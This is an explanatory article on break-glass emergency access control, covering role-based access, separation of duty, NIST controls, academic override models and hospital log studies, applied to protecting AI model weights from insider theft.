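# Break-glass emergency access to AI model weights and other protected systems

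## What is break-glass access?

Break-glass access is emergency access to a protected computer system that overrides a normal refusal, under stated conditions, and leaves a record for later review. Hospitals, industrial plants and cloud companies all use some form of it. The name compares it to the glass pane in front of emergency equipment, which anyone nearby can break, leaving visible evidence that it was used. Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, who write about medical devices, mention a fire extinguisher and a hospital's crash cart. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues mention a fire alarm in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a 2020 book by Google engineers.

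An engineer on call at an AI company might find at two in the morning that a training run has stopped across the whole cluster (the thousands of linked machines that train one model). The storage system seems to be at fault, but when the engineer logs in and types the command to reconnect it, the system denies access. The colleague who could approve an exception is asleep. Idle machines cost money by the hour, so the company wants the engineer to get through. But the same storage holds the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and the company doesn't want anyone to reach them alone because whoever copies them can run the model somewhere else.

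Whether an override is a sensible answer depends on why the access system refused.

### Roles, sessions and separation of duty

The usual way to decide who may do what is role-based access control (RBAC). David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992, and according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it has become the predominant model for advanced access control. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, build it from a handful of sets. A user is a person. A role is a job function, such as storage operator. A permission is an approval to perform some operation on some object: read this file, restart that service. Administrators attach permissions to roles and put people in roles. On logging in, a person opens a session and switches on some or all of their roles, and the permissions available in that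 session are simply everything those active roles carry:

*P(s) = ⋃ perms(r), taken over every role r active in session s*

The access system allows a request only if the permission it needs is in *P(s)*. So the simplest explanation of the two o'clock refusal is that no active role of the engineer's carries "reconnect the storage". (Perhaps the engineer holds the right role and forgot to switch it on, in which case the remedy takes a few seconds and no glass.)

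Other refusals come from rules about combinations of roles. Separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error requires deliberate collusion between several people. Ferraiolo and colleagues write a static rule as a pair *(R, n)*, where *R* is a set of conflicting roles and *n* is at least 2. No user may be assigned *n* or more of the roles in *R*. In one of their accounting examples, nobody may be both billing clerk and accounts receivable clerk, so *n* is 2. In another, a company might forbid anyone to hold three of the four roles in its purchasing department, so *n* is 3 and holding two is allowed.

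A dynamic rule applies the same pair to sessions, so no session may have *n* or more of the roles in *R* active. One person can then be a cashier at some times and a cashier supervisor at others, but not both at once, because the supervisor approves corrections to the cashier's open drawer.

The dynamic rule covers only one session at a time. Read literally, it would let one person request a copy of the weights, log out, log back in as the approver and grant the request. Preventing this requires either a static rule that bars anyone from holding both roles or a check that each request's approver and requester are different people. That check is two-party control, in which a second authorised person must approve a request before it takes effect.

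Static rules also prevent anyone from holding an all-powerful emergency role. Organisations often arrange roles in a hierarchy, where a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it, so an "emergency administrator" at the very top would have every permission. But Ferraiolo and colleagues apply static rules to inherited roles as well as to directly assigned ones. Anyone in the emergency role would count as both requester and approver, which the rule forbids, so the role can have no members. An organisation that enforces static separation of duty would have to make an exception to its ordinary access rules to use such a role.

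### The parts of a break-glass rule

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), provides for such an exception in control AC-3(10). NIST tells organisations to "employ an audited override of automated access control mechanisms" and lets each organisation define when the override may be used and which roles may use it.

Break-glass access is meant only for emergencies. NIST's examples of an emergency are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical missions or business functions. A stalled training run plausibly falls under the second, but so would many other events that are merely expensive and inconvenient. Regulators do not always clarify what counts. In *Emergency access* (2025), the US certification guide for health-record software, the government says it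 does not intend to specify what an emergency is or who would have authority to use the access. It asks only that the software be able to admit "an identified set of users" during an emergency.

Organisations should identify those users before an emergency. In the UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, the operations engineers who may have to bypass normal procedure encourage teams to agree with them in advance who the authorised parties are. Otherwise, the engineers may have to decide over the phone, at night, whether a stranger who says they run the cluster really does.

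Overrides also differ in scope, from adding one permission to one session to skipping the access check altogether. Barrett and colleagues define "breakglass" as a complete bypass of the authorisation system. AC-3(10) is compatible with either a narrow or a wide override. It sets no time limit, which NIST handles under a different control, AC-2(2), where emergency accounts should switch off automatically after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator".

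The record has to show who used the override and why, and preferably what they did with it. The American Medical Association describes hospital software that makes users authenticate again and enter a specific reason before opening a restricted chart, with compliance staff tracking each access. Records vary a lot in quality. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry showing that someone opened an interactive session gives no meaningful account of what they did in it.

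The last part is post-hoc review, which means examining an override after it has been used. In its guidance on emergency accounts for its Entra identity service, Microsoft asks customers to classify every use as a planned drill, a real emergency in which no administrator could use a regular account, or misuse. Customers are then asked to compare the logged actions with what the authorised use required.

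### Neighbouring arrangements

The label gets stretched. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that some organisations call any administrator account on their live systems "break glass", simply because such accounts can get past the usual controls. An administrator password that a whole team knows is standing access: it works at any time without a fresh request, and the log shows the account and not the person. NIST warns about the lack of accountability with shared accounts for this reason. The line is less clean than one would like, though, because Microsoft's own first recommendation is an emergency account that belongs to no individual, with credentials in a place that several administrators can reach. What keeps that account on the right side of the line is everything around it: the safe, the alert at each sign-in and the review. (Microsoft also offers individual emergency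 accounts as an alternative, and says that they promote accountability.)

Just-in-time access is a permission that someone requests through the normal process and receives for a limited period. It can look identical to break-glass access on the screen, with the same request for a reason and the same time limit. But the ordinary policy already allows a just-in-time request, whereas break-glass access begins after the ordinary policy has denied access. The two can also overlap. Barrett and colleagues suggest that approval by a second person for a broad level of access can itself serve as a break-glass mechanism for very unusual actions that have no workflow of their own.

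In delegation, someone who holds a permission passes it on to someone else. NIST's controls allow this under discretionary access control, where users may grant their own privileges to others, and forbid it under mandatory access control. Delegation doesn't require an emergency, and the recipient can't get any permission the delegator lacks. If the sleeping colleague had delegated storage permissions to the engineer before going to bed, the engineer wouldn't have needed an override.

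An unauthorised bypass may have the same technical effect as an override, but nobody agreed beforehand that the person could take that action under those conditions, and any record of it is incidental. An engineer who borrows a colleague's login or exploits a known bug to get the cluster running is bypassing the controls, even if the motives are good and the fix works.

### Missing a permission, or missing a second person

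The system may have refused the engineer for either of two reasons. One is that none of the engineer's active roles includes the storage permission. The company can then use a role override, an emergency grant of a permission that the person's roles do not include. This adds one permission to the set *P(s)* and leaves unchanged the rules that require two people for other actions. The engineer could also have all the permissions the job needs but lack a colleague's approval, which the command requires as well. The company then needs a separation-of-duty override, an emergency suspension of the rule that two different people must take part.

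Role overrides and separation-of-duty overrides could do different kinds of damage. A role override for the storage service exposes everything that service can do, which a careful designer can limit to a few actions. A separation-of-duty override removes the only control that prevents one person from carrying out a theft alone.

Someone can also grant the dangerous override while intending to grant the mild one. Static separation of duty, as Ferraiolo and colleagues define it, counts the roles a user belongs to, not permissions granted outside those roles. If the engineer's ordinary role lets them request an export of files from the protected storage, and an emergency grant adds the permission to approve exports, the engineer can now both request an export and approve it. Nobody has changed the separation-of-duty rule, and an automatic check of role assignments would find nothing wrong. Whoever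 writes the list of emergency permissions therefore has to compare each one with the permissions the recipient already holds.

### When the access system itself is down

So far the access system has been working. It evaluated a request and refused it. A working system can also handle an emergency request by confirming that the person is on the list, opening only the agreed scope, starting a timer and writing the log.

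In a lockout, a failure of the identity, approval or network systems shuts out the people who must repair them. Microsoft lists several ways this can happen. A company's sign-in provider may go down, or a phone network may fail so that nobody can receive the code that completes a login. A lockout can also happen when every administrator role requires approval to activate, only active administrators can approve, and no administrator is active.

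Accounts that can rescue an organisation from a lockout have to break most of the rules in the previous sections. Microsoft tells customers to keep them permanently active, give them credentials that never expire, and exempt them from sign-in policies that might block them. NIST likewise separates emergency accounts, which should expire, from "accounts of last resort", which remain available for use when the network is down and which no automatic process should disable. A lockout account is therefore a form of standing access, and its safety depends on physical storage and alarms.

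OpenAI experienced something close to a lockout on 11 December 2024. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), a new monitoring service overloaded the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages programs across the company's clusters. Engineers had identified the root cause by 3:16 p.m., but they needed the control plane to remove the service, and it was too overloaded for them to reach. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38 p.m. No access rule had blocked the engineers, and the account describes an outage of OpenAI's products without mentioning a training run. OpenAI responded by promising break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the control plane "in any circumstances". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a blog post, compares the episode with Facebook's 2021 outage,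 when engineers had similar problems.

A lockout can also turn a role problem into a separation-of-duty problem. If the approval service has failed, whoever repairs it must act without its approval. The recovery account then bypasses two-party control unless the company has arranged a substitute for the second person, such as a safe that takes two people to open.

### Two NIST controls in tension

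The NIST catalogue that contains AC-3(10), the audited override, also contains AC-3(2), dual authorisation. Under AC-3(2), two authorised people must approve any privileged command or other action that the organisation chooses to protect. NIST gives insider threats as the reason for this control and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. If an organisation adopts both controls, AC-3(10) is worded broadly enough to cover an override of the two-person requirement.

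NIST acknowledges the difficulty in its discussion of AC-3(2), where it asks organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Its discussion of AC-3(10) is broader and also covers threats to business functions. A stalled training run threatens a business function but does not usually put anyone's safety at risk. NIST's wording therefore gives the company a decent argument for granting the engineer a missing storage permission, but a much weaker one for waiving the second person's approval. This is an inference from two short discussions that do not mention AI, and NIST leaves the choice to the organisation. NIST also lets organisations decide whether to adopt dual authorisation at all. The csf.tools reference page *AC-3* does not list it in any of the baselines, which are the standard sets of controls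 from which organisations start.

### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

Getting this choice wrong can do more harm when the protected system holds model weights. Weights are the very large collection of numbers that a neural network uses to turn input into output, and training adjusts them until the output is good. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the US policy institute RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. They result from the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND warns that an attacker who got them would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Because weights are stored as files, a thief can copy them without removing the originals and run the copy on other hardware, where the developer's access rules don't apply.

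The closest evidence on what happens after someone steals model weights comes from models that developers publish deliberately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such models, says that nobody can recall them after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. A thief with a private copy could do the same. If an engineer misconfigures storage during emergency access, a colleague can fix it later, but copied weights will remain wherever the engineer sent them, even if a review establishes who took them and the company closes the account and calls a lawyer.

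## How does an access-control model represent an override?

Plain role-based access control cannot represent an override. The system checks a request against *P(s)*, the permissions of the session's active roles, and either grants or denies it. A company can still lock an emergency password in a safe, but then its access policy doesn't determine who may use the password or what has to happen afterwards. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, complained that most break-glass techniques were added to access control in this ad hoc way. They and others have proposed ways to write the override into the policy itself.

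Nearly all of these designs come from healthcare and are meant mainly to avoid refusals that harm a patient. Some of their choices look much worse for model weights, because nobody can recover the weights after a theft.

### A third answer

*How to securely break into RBAC* (Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues, 2009) presents BTG-RBAC, a model that adds "break the glass" (BTG) as a third answer beside grant and deny. *Break the Glass policies* (Chadwick, 2009) explains that this answer means the user doesn't have access but will get it if they decide to break the glass. The application then warns the user that they will have to account for what follows, and the user chooses whether to go ahead.

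The model also has to record whether the glass is broken. In *Draft BTG Profile* (2010), a mailing-list discussion about the policy language XACML, Smith quotes Chadwick's description of a stored value that is false while the glass is intact and true once someone has broken it. One glass can cover a single resource or a group of them, and a single action or several. The policy specifies who may break it and who may repair it, typically a manager. In the same discussion, Chadwick tells Davis that a person who can use the override needs two separate permissions, one to break the glass and one to access the resource if the glass is broken.

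From this description, the decision for a user *u* who wants a permission *p* runs as follows:

1. If *u*'s active roles carry *p* outright, grant.
2. Otherwise, if *u* may not use *p* even with the glass broken, deny.
3. Otherwise, if someone has already broken the glass on *p*, grant.
4. Otherwise, answer BTG if *u* may break the glass, and deny if not.

A user who accepts the BTG answer triggers its obligations, which are actions that must accompany a decision. Chadwick's examples include writing an audit record, emailing the user's manager and resetting the glass after 30 minutes. If the system can't meet the obligations, the glass should stay intact, since nobody would know to ask the user for an explanation. A policy can list fallback obligations for such a failure. So before granting access, a BTG-RBAC system checks that the user has the right to break the glass, has chosen to do so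 and has set off the required alerts. The reviewer decides whether there was an emergency.

The third step is weak because, until somebody repairs the glass, other people in the same role can use the resource with no obligations. Chadwick recognised this problem and compared it to asking whether a hotel guest should have to explain leaving by a fire door that another guest has already opened. If an engineer on a training cluster broke the glass on the weight store for a good reason and nobody repaired it for half an hour, any colleague with the same role could read the weights during that time without giving a reason.

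Ferreira later came to think that this invited abuse. Ferreira and Lenzini, in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation* (2016), drop the shared state, so that each person has to break the glass individually. In their version, *π* is the set of all pairs of users and permissions that the policy contains, and *a* is the user's reply to the warning:

- allow if *(u, p) ∈ π*
- allow if *(u, p) ∉ π*, but *(u, BTG(p)) ∈ π* and *a* = yes
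- deny otherwise

*BTG(p)* is a permission like any other. The one security requirement for this version is that nobody has it by default, so the policy must list it.

Davis, a security architect at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, objected to any special permission for overrides. Davis argued that a clinician who meets a warning on a celebrity's record already belongs to the group that may view records, so the override adds only the choice to continue. Davis compared this with a high school where every student may pull the fire alarm and those who do so falsely face discipline. That policy is sensible for a large hospital, where any clinician may have to treat the patient. Few people ever need to access model weights at night, though, and an explicit permission lets a company keep the list of people who can do so short.

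The third answer may also matter less than it seems. Rich Levinson, another participant in the XACML discussions, described a 2008 demonstration that achieved much the same result with two answers. The system denied the request, and the user asked again with an extra permission attached. Chadwick replied that neither the user nor the application would know when a second request was worth making. The dispute was about convenience and network traffic. With either design, the policy must record who may override a refusal.

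### Emergency policies in layers

Brucker and Petritsch manage without a third answer. Their model stacks emergency policies on top of the regular one, and each policy permits everything the one below it permits, plus something more:

*P₀ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ … ⊆ Pₙ*

The system checks each request against the regular policy, *P₀*, first, then moves up through the levels until one permits the request. Petritsch explains this order in *Scenarios for XACML policies* (2011). Suppose physicians inherit all the permissions of nurses, the regular policy lets physicians read a certain chart, and an emergency policy lets nurses read it. Both policies then permit a physician to read the chart. Checking the regular policy first lets the physician do ordinary work without setting off an alarm.

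Each level can have its own obligations, which might range from getting a supervisor's permission to triggering an alarm at a federal privacy commission. Asking the user to confirm the override is also an obligation. The system tries the levels from lowest to highest, so a request meets the mildest obligations that allow it. Administrators can also switch levels on and off. An AI company could keep one emergency level always active, where operators may reconnect storage with only a log entry required, and a higher level normally off, where named people may reach the weights once a supervisor has agreed. How much the access-control model checks before access depends on the level, and a level with few prior conditions relies almost entirely on review afterwards.

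Brucker and Petritsch can call their approach generic because its layers need only a yes or no from any underlying access-control model. Their project page, *Generic Break Glass*, lists implementations on XACML and on two role-based modelling languages.

The layering makes two-party control harder to maintain, because Petritsch combines the levels with a rule under which a permit at any level takes precedence over a denial at another. Suppose the company writes two-party control into *P₀* as a denial that stops people from approving their own exports. If a higher level permits the on-call engineer to approve exports and doesn't repeat the denial, the engineer can approve their own. The company would have to repeat the denial at every level where it should still apply. Tasali and colleagues complain more generally that the design includes little verification of how emergency policies behave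 once a hospital combines them with its other policies.

### Exceptions that someone foresaw

Some overrides respond to events that nobody imagined, while others happen every week because the ordinary policy is out of date. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* (2008), separate the two. They divide the policy into four spaces, which the system consults in this order:

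1. *Authorised accesses* are normal practice. If a rule here permits the request, the system grants it.
2. *Denied accesses* are known abuses. If a rule here applies, the system refuses, and no emergency changes that.
3. *Planned exceptions* are unusual requests that somebody foresaw and wrote rules for.
4. *Unplanned exceptions* are everything else. The system grants the request and logs it for a supervisor to examine.

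The third space contains two kinds of rule. An authorisation states a sufficient condition for access. For example, a nurse may read the data of a colleague's patient in an emergency after filling in a privacy form. A restriction states a necessary condition, such as that the nurse must be on duty. The system refuses a request that fails any applicable restriction, and otherwise grants it if at least one authorisation succeeds.

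If no authorisation succeeds, the request passes to the fourth space, where the system grants it anyway. A nurse who is on duty but skips the privacy form therefore still gets the data, and the system records the access in the supervisor's log. In this scheme only restrictions and denials can block access, so an important safeguard written as an authorisation affects only how the system records the access.

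Ardagna and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a four-year-old whose injuries make a doctor suspect abuse. A police officer gets the child's records under a planned exception for criminal investigations. No rule covers the social worker's request, so the system grants it as an unplanned exception and alerts the supervisor, who may then write a planned exception for social workers. If the supervisor had instead found an employee selling records to an insurer, the result would have been disciplinary action and a new rule denying such access. In this model, review also serves to improve the rules so that fewer requests become unplanned exceptions.

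Granting requests that nobody foresaw makes sense if delay might kill someone. It would be reckless for model weights, because the company would write a rule against a theft only after discovering the first one. The first three spaces would work well enough at an AI company, provided that the last one refused any request involving weights.

### How much an override opens, and for how long

Tasali and colleagues criticize earlier break-glass designs for offering either unrestricted access or no override. Their design, controlled break-the-glass (BTG), builds on attribute-based access control, which grants or denies access based on characteristics of the user, resource, action and environment, such as a clinician's shift or a device's status. A clinician who breaks the glass opens a session for one patient. During the session, an additional policy automatically overrides denials for that patient's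 records and devices, within limits the hospital sets, so the clinician doesn't have to request a separate override for each infusion pump. The system returns to its earlier secure state when the clinician signals that the emergency is over. Tasali and colleagues formally verified a sample policy but left building the system and measuring its speed to later work.

They deliberately set no default time limit, because a clinician might forget about the limit and lose access during treatment. NIST's advice on emergency accounts favours automatic expiry. On a cluster, losing access during a repair would be annoying and perhaps expensive. But if the engineer is the insider the company fears, a session that lasts until the engineer ends it is hardly different from standing access.

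Controlled BTG also reverses Chadwick's rule about failed obligations. If the system can't write the log or send the alert, it still opens access, in a state that Tasali and colleagues call "uncontrolled BTG", and the hospital compensates with more auditing afterwards, up to a full manual audit. But when the log fails, auditors have the least evidence for the cases that most need checking. Chadwick's rule, however, could keep engineers out during a lockout when they need access to repair the broken alert system. A company could reasonably use Tasali and colleagues' rule for restarting services and Chadwick's for reading weights.

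None of the designs so far requires evidence of an emergency unless the policy writer adds that condition. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) makes evidence part of the request. Instead of specifying a record, the request contains the clinician's identity, a biometric claim about who the patient is, and measurements such as heart rate and blood oxygen. The system infers the patient's condition from the measurements and discloses only the relevant part of the record. In simulations on synthetic data, this removed most of the irrelevant material. An AI company might similarly require a live storage alarm before granting emergency access. That would be weaker evidence than a patient's measurements, though, because an operator who can restart the storage service can probably trigger the alarm by making the service fail.

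Evidence may also be missing or contradictory. In either case, *Rumpole*, a thesis from Imperial College London, lets the policy impose heavier obligations or involve other people in the override. This stricter approach suits model weights better than the hospital default of granting access when in doubt.

### Why keep break-glass apart from delegation?

A system could perhaps do without break-glass by letting people delegate permissions to themselves. Jason Crampton and Charles Morisset showed that self-delegation can imitate break-glass if the system allows it only when nobody else with the same or a higher role is logged in. Ferreira and Lenzini accept this result but argue for keeping self-delegation and break-glass separate.

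One argument for modeling break-glass separately from self-delegation is that they imply different levels of trust. In self-delegation, a doctor who trusts an assistant lets the assistant take a permission whenever the assistant sees fit. This implies more trust than ordinary delegation because the doctor can revoke a permission granted directly, but in this model only the assistant can revoke a self-granted one. Break-glass implies less trust than ordinary delegation. It is a violation that the hospital tolerates but expects to be rare, and the person has to justify it by an exceptional situation. If self-delegation served both purposes, a reviewer reading the log couldn't tell a trusted assistant's routine choice from an emergency.

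There is also a formal reason to distinguish break-glass permission, *BTG(p)*, from the right to delegate *p* to oneself. Write *Dᵥ(p)* for the permission to delegate *p* to *v*. Ferreira and Lenzini require that anyone who starts out with *Dᵥ(p)* also has *p*, so that every delegated permission traces back to someone who held it from the beginning. Under this requirement, giving *u* the right of self-delegation, *Dᵤ(p)*, at the outset is pointless because *u* must already have *p*. *BTG(p)* is useful only to someone who lacks *p*, so it would be useless if it were the same as self-delegation.

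The argument is strongest in the paper's setting, where doctors and patients manage permissions among themselves with no central administrator. A security team at an AI company could ban every other use of self-delegation and would then lose little by using it to implement break-glass, though it would still want to label break-glass access separately in the log.

Ferreira and Lenzini also combine the two mechanisms. In their running example, Dr John goes travelling and gives an assistant, Michel, the right to break the glass to pass access to a patient's test results to a substitute, Dr Mario. Michel never gains the right to read the results, and Dr Mario gains nothing until Michel acts. A duty manager who can't read weights could likewise have an emergency power to pass reading permission to a particular engineer, and neither could reach the weights alone. The manager would have to receive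 that power from somebody who has the permission. Ferreira and Lenzini also require this, but they overlook it when they suggest that a hospital manager could start out with such a power over records the manager can't read.

### Overriding the rules about pairs of people

The designs above mostly concern a person who lacks a permission. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck (2014), in *Model-driven specification and enforcement of RBAC break-glass policies*, also cover the case where the obstacle is a rule about who does which task. They model work as a process made up of tasks, and call each run of it, such as one patient's examination, a process instance. Four kinds of rule can link two tasks:

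- *Static mutual exclusion*: the same person may never do both, in any instance.
- *Dynamic mutual exclusion*: the same person may not do both within one instance.
- *Subject binding*: the same person must do both within one instance.
- *Role binding*: people in the same role must do both, though they need not be the same person.

In the hospital example, the physician who examines a patient must also work out the treatment options (a subject binding), and a different physician must confirm the treatment (a dynamic exclusion). Normally, only senior physicians may confirm. If none is available, a break-glass policy can let a junior physician confirm the treatment. This is a role override, and it still involves two physicians. If the only physician there is a senior one, the policy has to let that physician confirm their own plan, which is a separation-of-duty override.

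The model handles the two exclusions differently. Static exclusion prevents anyone from holding both tasks, so the policy must explicitly list the second task as "breakable" by a particular role or person. With dynamic exclusion, the physician may already hold both tasks and be competent in each, so there is no new task to list, and the override only lets the physician break the rule against doing both in one instance. An override can also break a binding, so that a colleague can take over a task if the physician who has to finish it has an accident.

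The definitions make clear how much an override of an exclusion removes. Let *x* and *y* be two mutually exclusive tasks in one instance, with *x* carried out under an override, and let *e* give the person who did each. The ordinary requirement is *e(x) ≠ e(y)*. In its place, Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck put:

*e(x) ≠ e(y) or e(x) = e(y)*

This is true whoever did the work, so nothing remains of the exclusion for that pair of tasks.

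After an override, the system marks the instance as broken and starts a review process, in which a physician who wasn't involved checks the examination results and the treatment plan. Requiring a deliberate step prevents accidental overrides, but it doesn't stop a thief, who acts deliberately, and the review begins only after the task is complete. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck therefore overstate the protection when they say that the deliberate step and the review of every broken instance prevent abuse. The model also doesn't check for an emergency, so anyone with a break-glass privilege can use it "whenever it seems suitable".

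### One engineer and two conflicting roles

Suppose the on-call engineer from the stalled training run holds one role, Cluster Operator, which covers restarting services and reconnecting storage. Weights can leave the protected environment only when a Weight Reader stages a copy and an Export Approver releases it. A dynamic separation-of-duty rule, *({Weight Reader, Export Approver}, 2)*, forbids any session in which both roles are active. The table compares three scenarios for the engineer that night.

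| Version | Active roles | Conflicting roles active | What the engineer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Role override | Cluster Operator, Weight Reader | 1 | Stage a copy |
| (b) Role override with the exclusion suspended | Cluster Operator, Weight Reader, Export Approver | 2 | Stage a copy and release it |
| (c) First session | Cluster Operator, Weight Reader | 1 | Stage a copy |
| (c) Second session | Cluster Operator, Export Approver | 1 | Release the copy staged earlier |

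In version (a), the engineer has to check whether the weight files survived the storage fault, so an override activates Weight Reader. The system counts one conflicting role, which is below the limit of two, and allows the session. The engineer can read the weights and stage a copy, but the command to release it fails, and a colleague in the Export Approver role would have to run it. The exclusion protects the weights only if the assumption about routes holds, because a Weight Reader who could save the files to a laptop would not need the release command.

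In version (b), the engineer also asks for the Export Approver role. This would give the engineer two conflicting roles, so the system refuses until a further override suspends the separation-of-duty rule for this session. The engineer can then stage a copy of the weights and release it a minute later. Even if the log is flawless, a reviewer might not read it until the next morning, hours after the weights have left. A separation-of-duty override therefore removes the two-person requirement, which a role override can leave intact.

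Version (c) achieves the same result with two role overrides. The engineer activates Weight Reader, stages a copy, logs out, logs in again and activates Export Approver. Neither session breaks the rule, so the system never requires a separation-of-duty override. A reviewer who looks at each session separately sees two modest requests. This could happen wherever the list of emergency permissions lets the same person activate either role.

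A dynamic rule could prevent this if a "session" covered the whole task, but a task may take days or weeks, according to *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) from the standards body OASIS. OASIS instead treats conflicting roles as a stand-in for conflicting actions and has the system track the actions themselves. When the system permits an action under such a rule, the component that enforces decisions records who did what to which resource. It attaches that record to every later request for the same resource, and the policy denies the request if the same person has already performed a conflicting action.

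With such records, the second session in version (c) fails, because they show that the engineer asking to release the copy also staged it. The check applies whether the permission to release came from a role, an emergency grant or anything else, so it also catches a permission granted outside the roles, which a static rule would miss. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck's dynamic exclusion offers similar protection, because it applies to the whole process instance and the model keeps a history of who carried out each task.

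OASIS lets a policy set a time after which the system may discard the records, so an engineer could wait for them to lapse unless the staged copy expires first. Each record also belongs to a particular resource identifier, so if the engineer can duplicate the staged file under a new name, the duplicate starts with no history unless the system carries it over. Barrett and colleagues define breakglass as an override that skips the authorisation system altogether. Such an override would neither consult these records nor add to them.

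## What happened when hospitals adopted it?

Hospitals adopted break-glass access early, and trade associations for medical-imaging companies published a joint white paper on it in 2004. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that hospitals hesitate to block even doubtful access, because a mistaken refusal can make a patient worse or lead to death. Hospitals therefore tend to give staff broad access, let them authorise themselves in an emergency, and look for abuse afterwards.

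Care also doesn't follow fixed roles. A patient may arrive with one diagnosis, get another after a test and move between wards several times before anyone finds the real problem, and each move changes who needs the record. In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Lillian Røstad concludes that such processes are hard to map to strict rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them when something unexpected happens. Røstad also observes that health care allows access when in doubt, while most other safety-critical systems refuse it, according to Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records.

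In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, and to implement them as needed (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). The rule doesn't prescribe an override button, and its wording covers both a power cut that takes down the record system and a doctor whose role lacks a permission. Emergency access is already classed as a "required" safeguard, as opposed to an "addressable" one, which an organisation may replace if it documents why. In January 2025 the US health department published a proposal to tighten the rule that would, among other changes, largely end this distinction.

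### A warning in Porto

Break-glass access in a hospital used to mean walking into the medical records room. Anyone who got in could read any record there, and would be questioned only if somebody saw them and became suspicious. *How to break access control in a controlled manner* (2006), by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes an electronic system to replace this arrangement at the São João hospital in Porto, Portugal. Two of the designers, Ferreira and Chadwick, later worked on the BTG-RBAC model.

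A user searches for a patient as usual. If the access rules would refuse the request, the system displays a message that the user can still see the record by breaking the glass, and that it will log everything they do. The screen freezes until the user decides and chooses a reason. If the user goes ahead, the system looks up the user's superiors in a table of who reports to whom in each department and notifies them.

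The designers wanted to combine maximum freedom with maximum responsibility, but they already saw two ways the responsibility might fail. Managers might get so many notices that they stopped checking them, and the table of superiors would need constant upkeep because hospital staff often change roles and departments.

The hospital started using the override in May 2009 for reports containing genetic information. A 2005 Portuguese law restricts these reports to professionals whose specialty is directly related to genetics, and the hospital's ethics committee and board decided who qualified. Anyone else who tried to open a report got a pop-up window describing the law and the possible consequences. To continue, they had to state that they belonged (or should belong) to the authorised group, state that the matter was urgent, or write their own reason.

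*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the logs before and after the change. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| | November 2007 to April 2009, no warning | May 2009 to December 2012, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Accesses by the authorised group | 159 | 567 |
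| Completed accesses by everyone else | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts by everyone else that ended at the warning | none | 2,537 |
| Everyone else's share of completed accesses | 84% | 84% |

The warning had some effect, since 45% of the 5,608 attempts by people outside the group ended there. Ferreira and colleagues count these as unauthorised accesses that the override feature prevented, which probably overstates its effect. The three people who broke the glass most often also backed out often, one of them about half the time. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that such users closed the window, tried again and went through once they saw no other way in, so one person's visit could count as both a prevented access and a completed one.

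People outside the group still accounted for five in every six completed accesses. Their accesses rose from about 47 a month to about 70, although the number of available reports also grew considerably. If five-sixths of the reading happens by exception, either the list of authorised people is wrong or many people are reading reports they shouldn't.

The reasons users gave suggest that the problem was mostly the list of authorised users. Users cited urgency in 40% of the overrides and said they belonged to the authorised group in 27%. In the remaining third, they wrote their own reason, and about half of those reasons were that the user was the patient's doctor and had requested the test. The policy treated these doctors as exceptions, although the doctor who orders a test arguably has as good a claim as anyone to read the result.

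The reasons are weak evidence, however. Each of the three heaviest users settled on one answer and kept to it for years. One chose urgency for 134 of 137 overrides. Another chose membership of the group all 131 times, and the third typed that they had asked for the patient's exam 124 times. All of this may have been true. But somebody reading out of curiosity could have left exactly the same log, and Ferreira and colleagues didn't know whether anyone at the hospital was following up the justifications at all. (The log also contained six empty reasons, which the system was supposed to make impossible.)

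### When the exception is normal

Porto's figures concern one unusually sensitive kind of report. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied a Norwegian hospital record system that relied on exceptions much more widely. They concluded that too many staff used the exceptions, and used them too often, for the word "exception" to fit. Auditing the log for misuse was impractical because it was huge and most of the recorded reasons were either stock phrases from a menu or too vague to check. Røstad and Edsberg used the minority of informative reasons to work out what access staff needed for routine work.

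Hystad gives figures from Røstad's thesis, which may or may not describe the same logs as the 2006 paper. They cover one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The hospitals had two separate overrides:

- *Actualisation* was for access that was lawful and normal but that the rules had failed to foresee. The user chose a reason and carried on.
- *Emergency access* was for real emergencies. Systems of this kind typically make the user give a reason and retype their password, open only part of the record at a time, and close it again after a set period.

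Staff used actualisation, the ordinary override, 54,096 times, or in 17% of all record accesses. They used emergency access 67 times, about once for every 800 actualisations. Hystad puts emergency access at 0.07% of all accesses, but if 54,096 is 17% of the total, the total is about 318,000 and the emergency share is about 0.02%.

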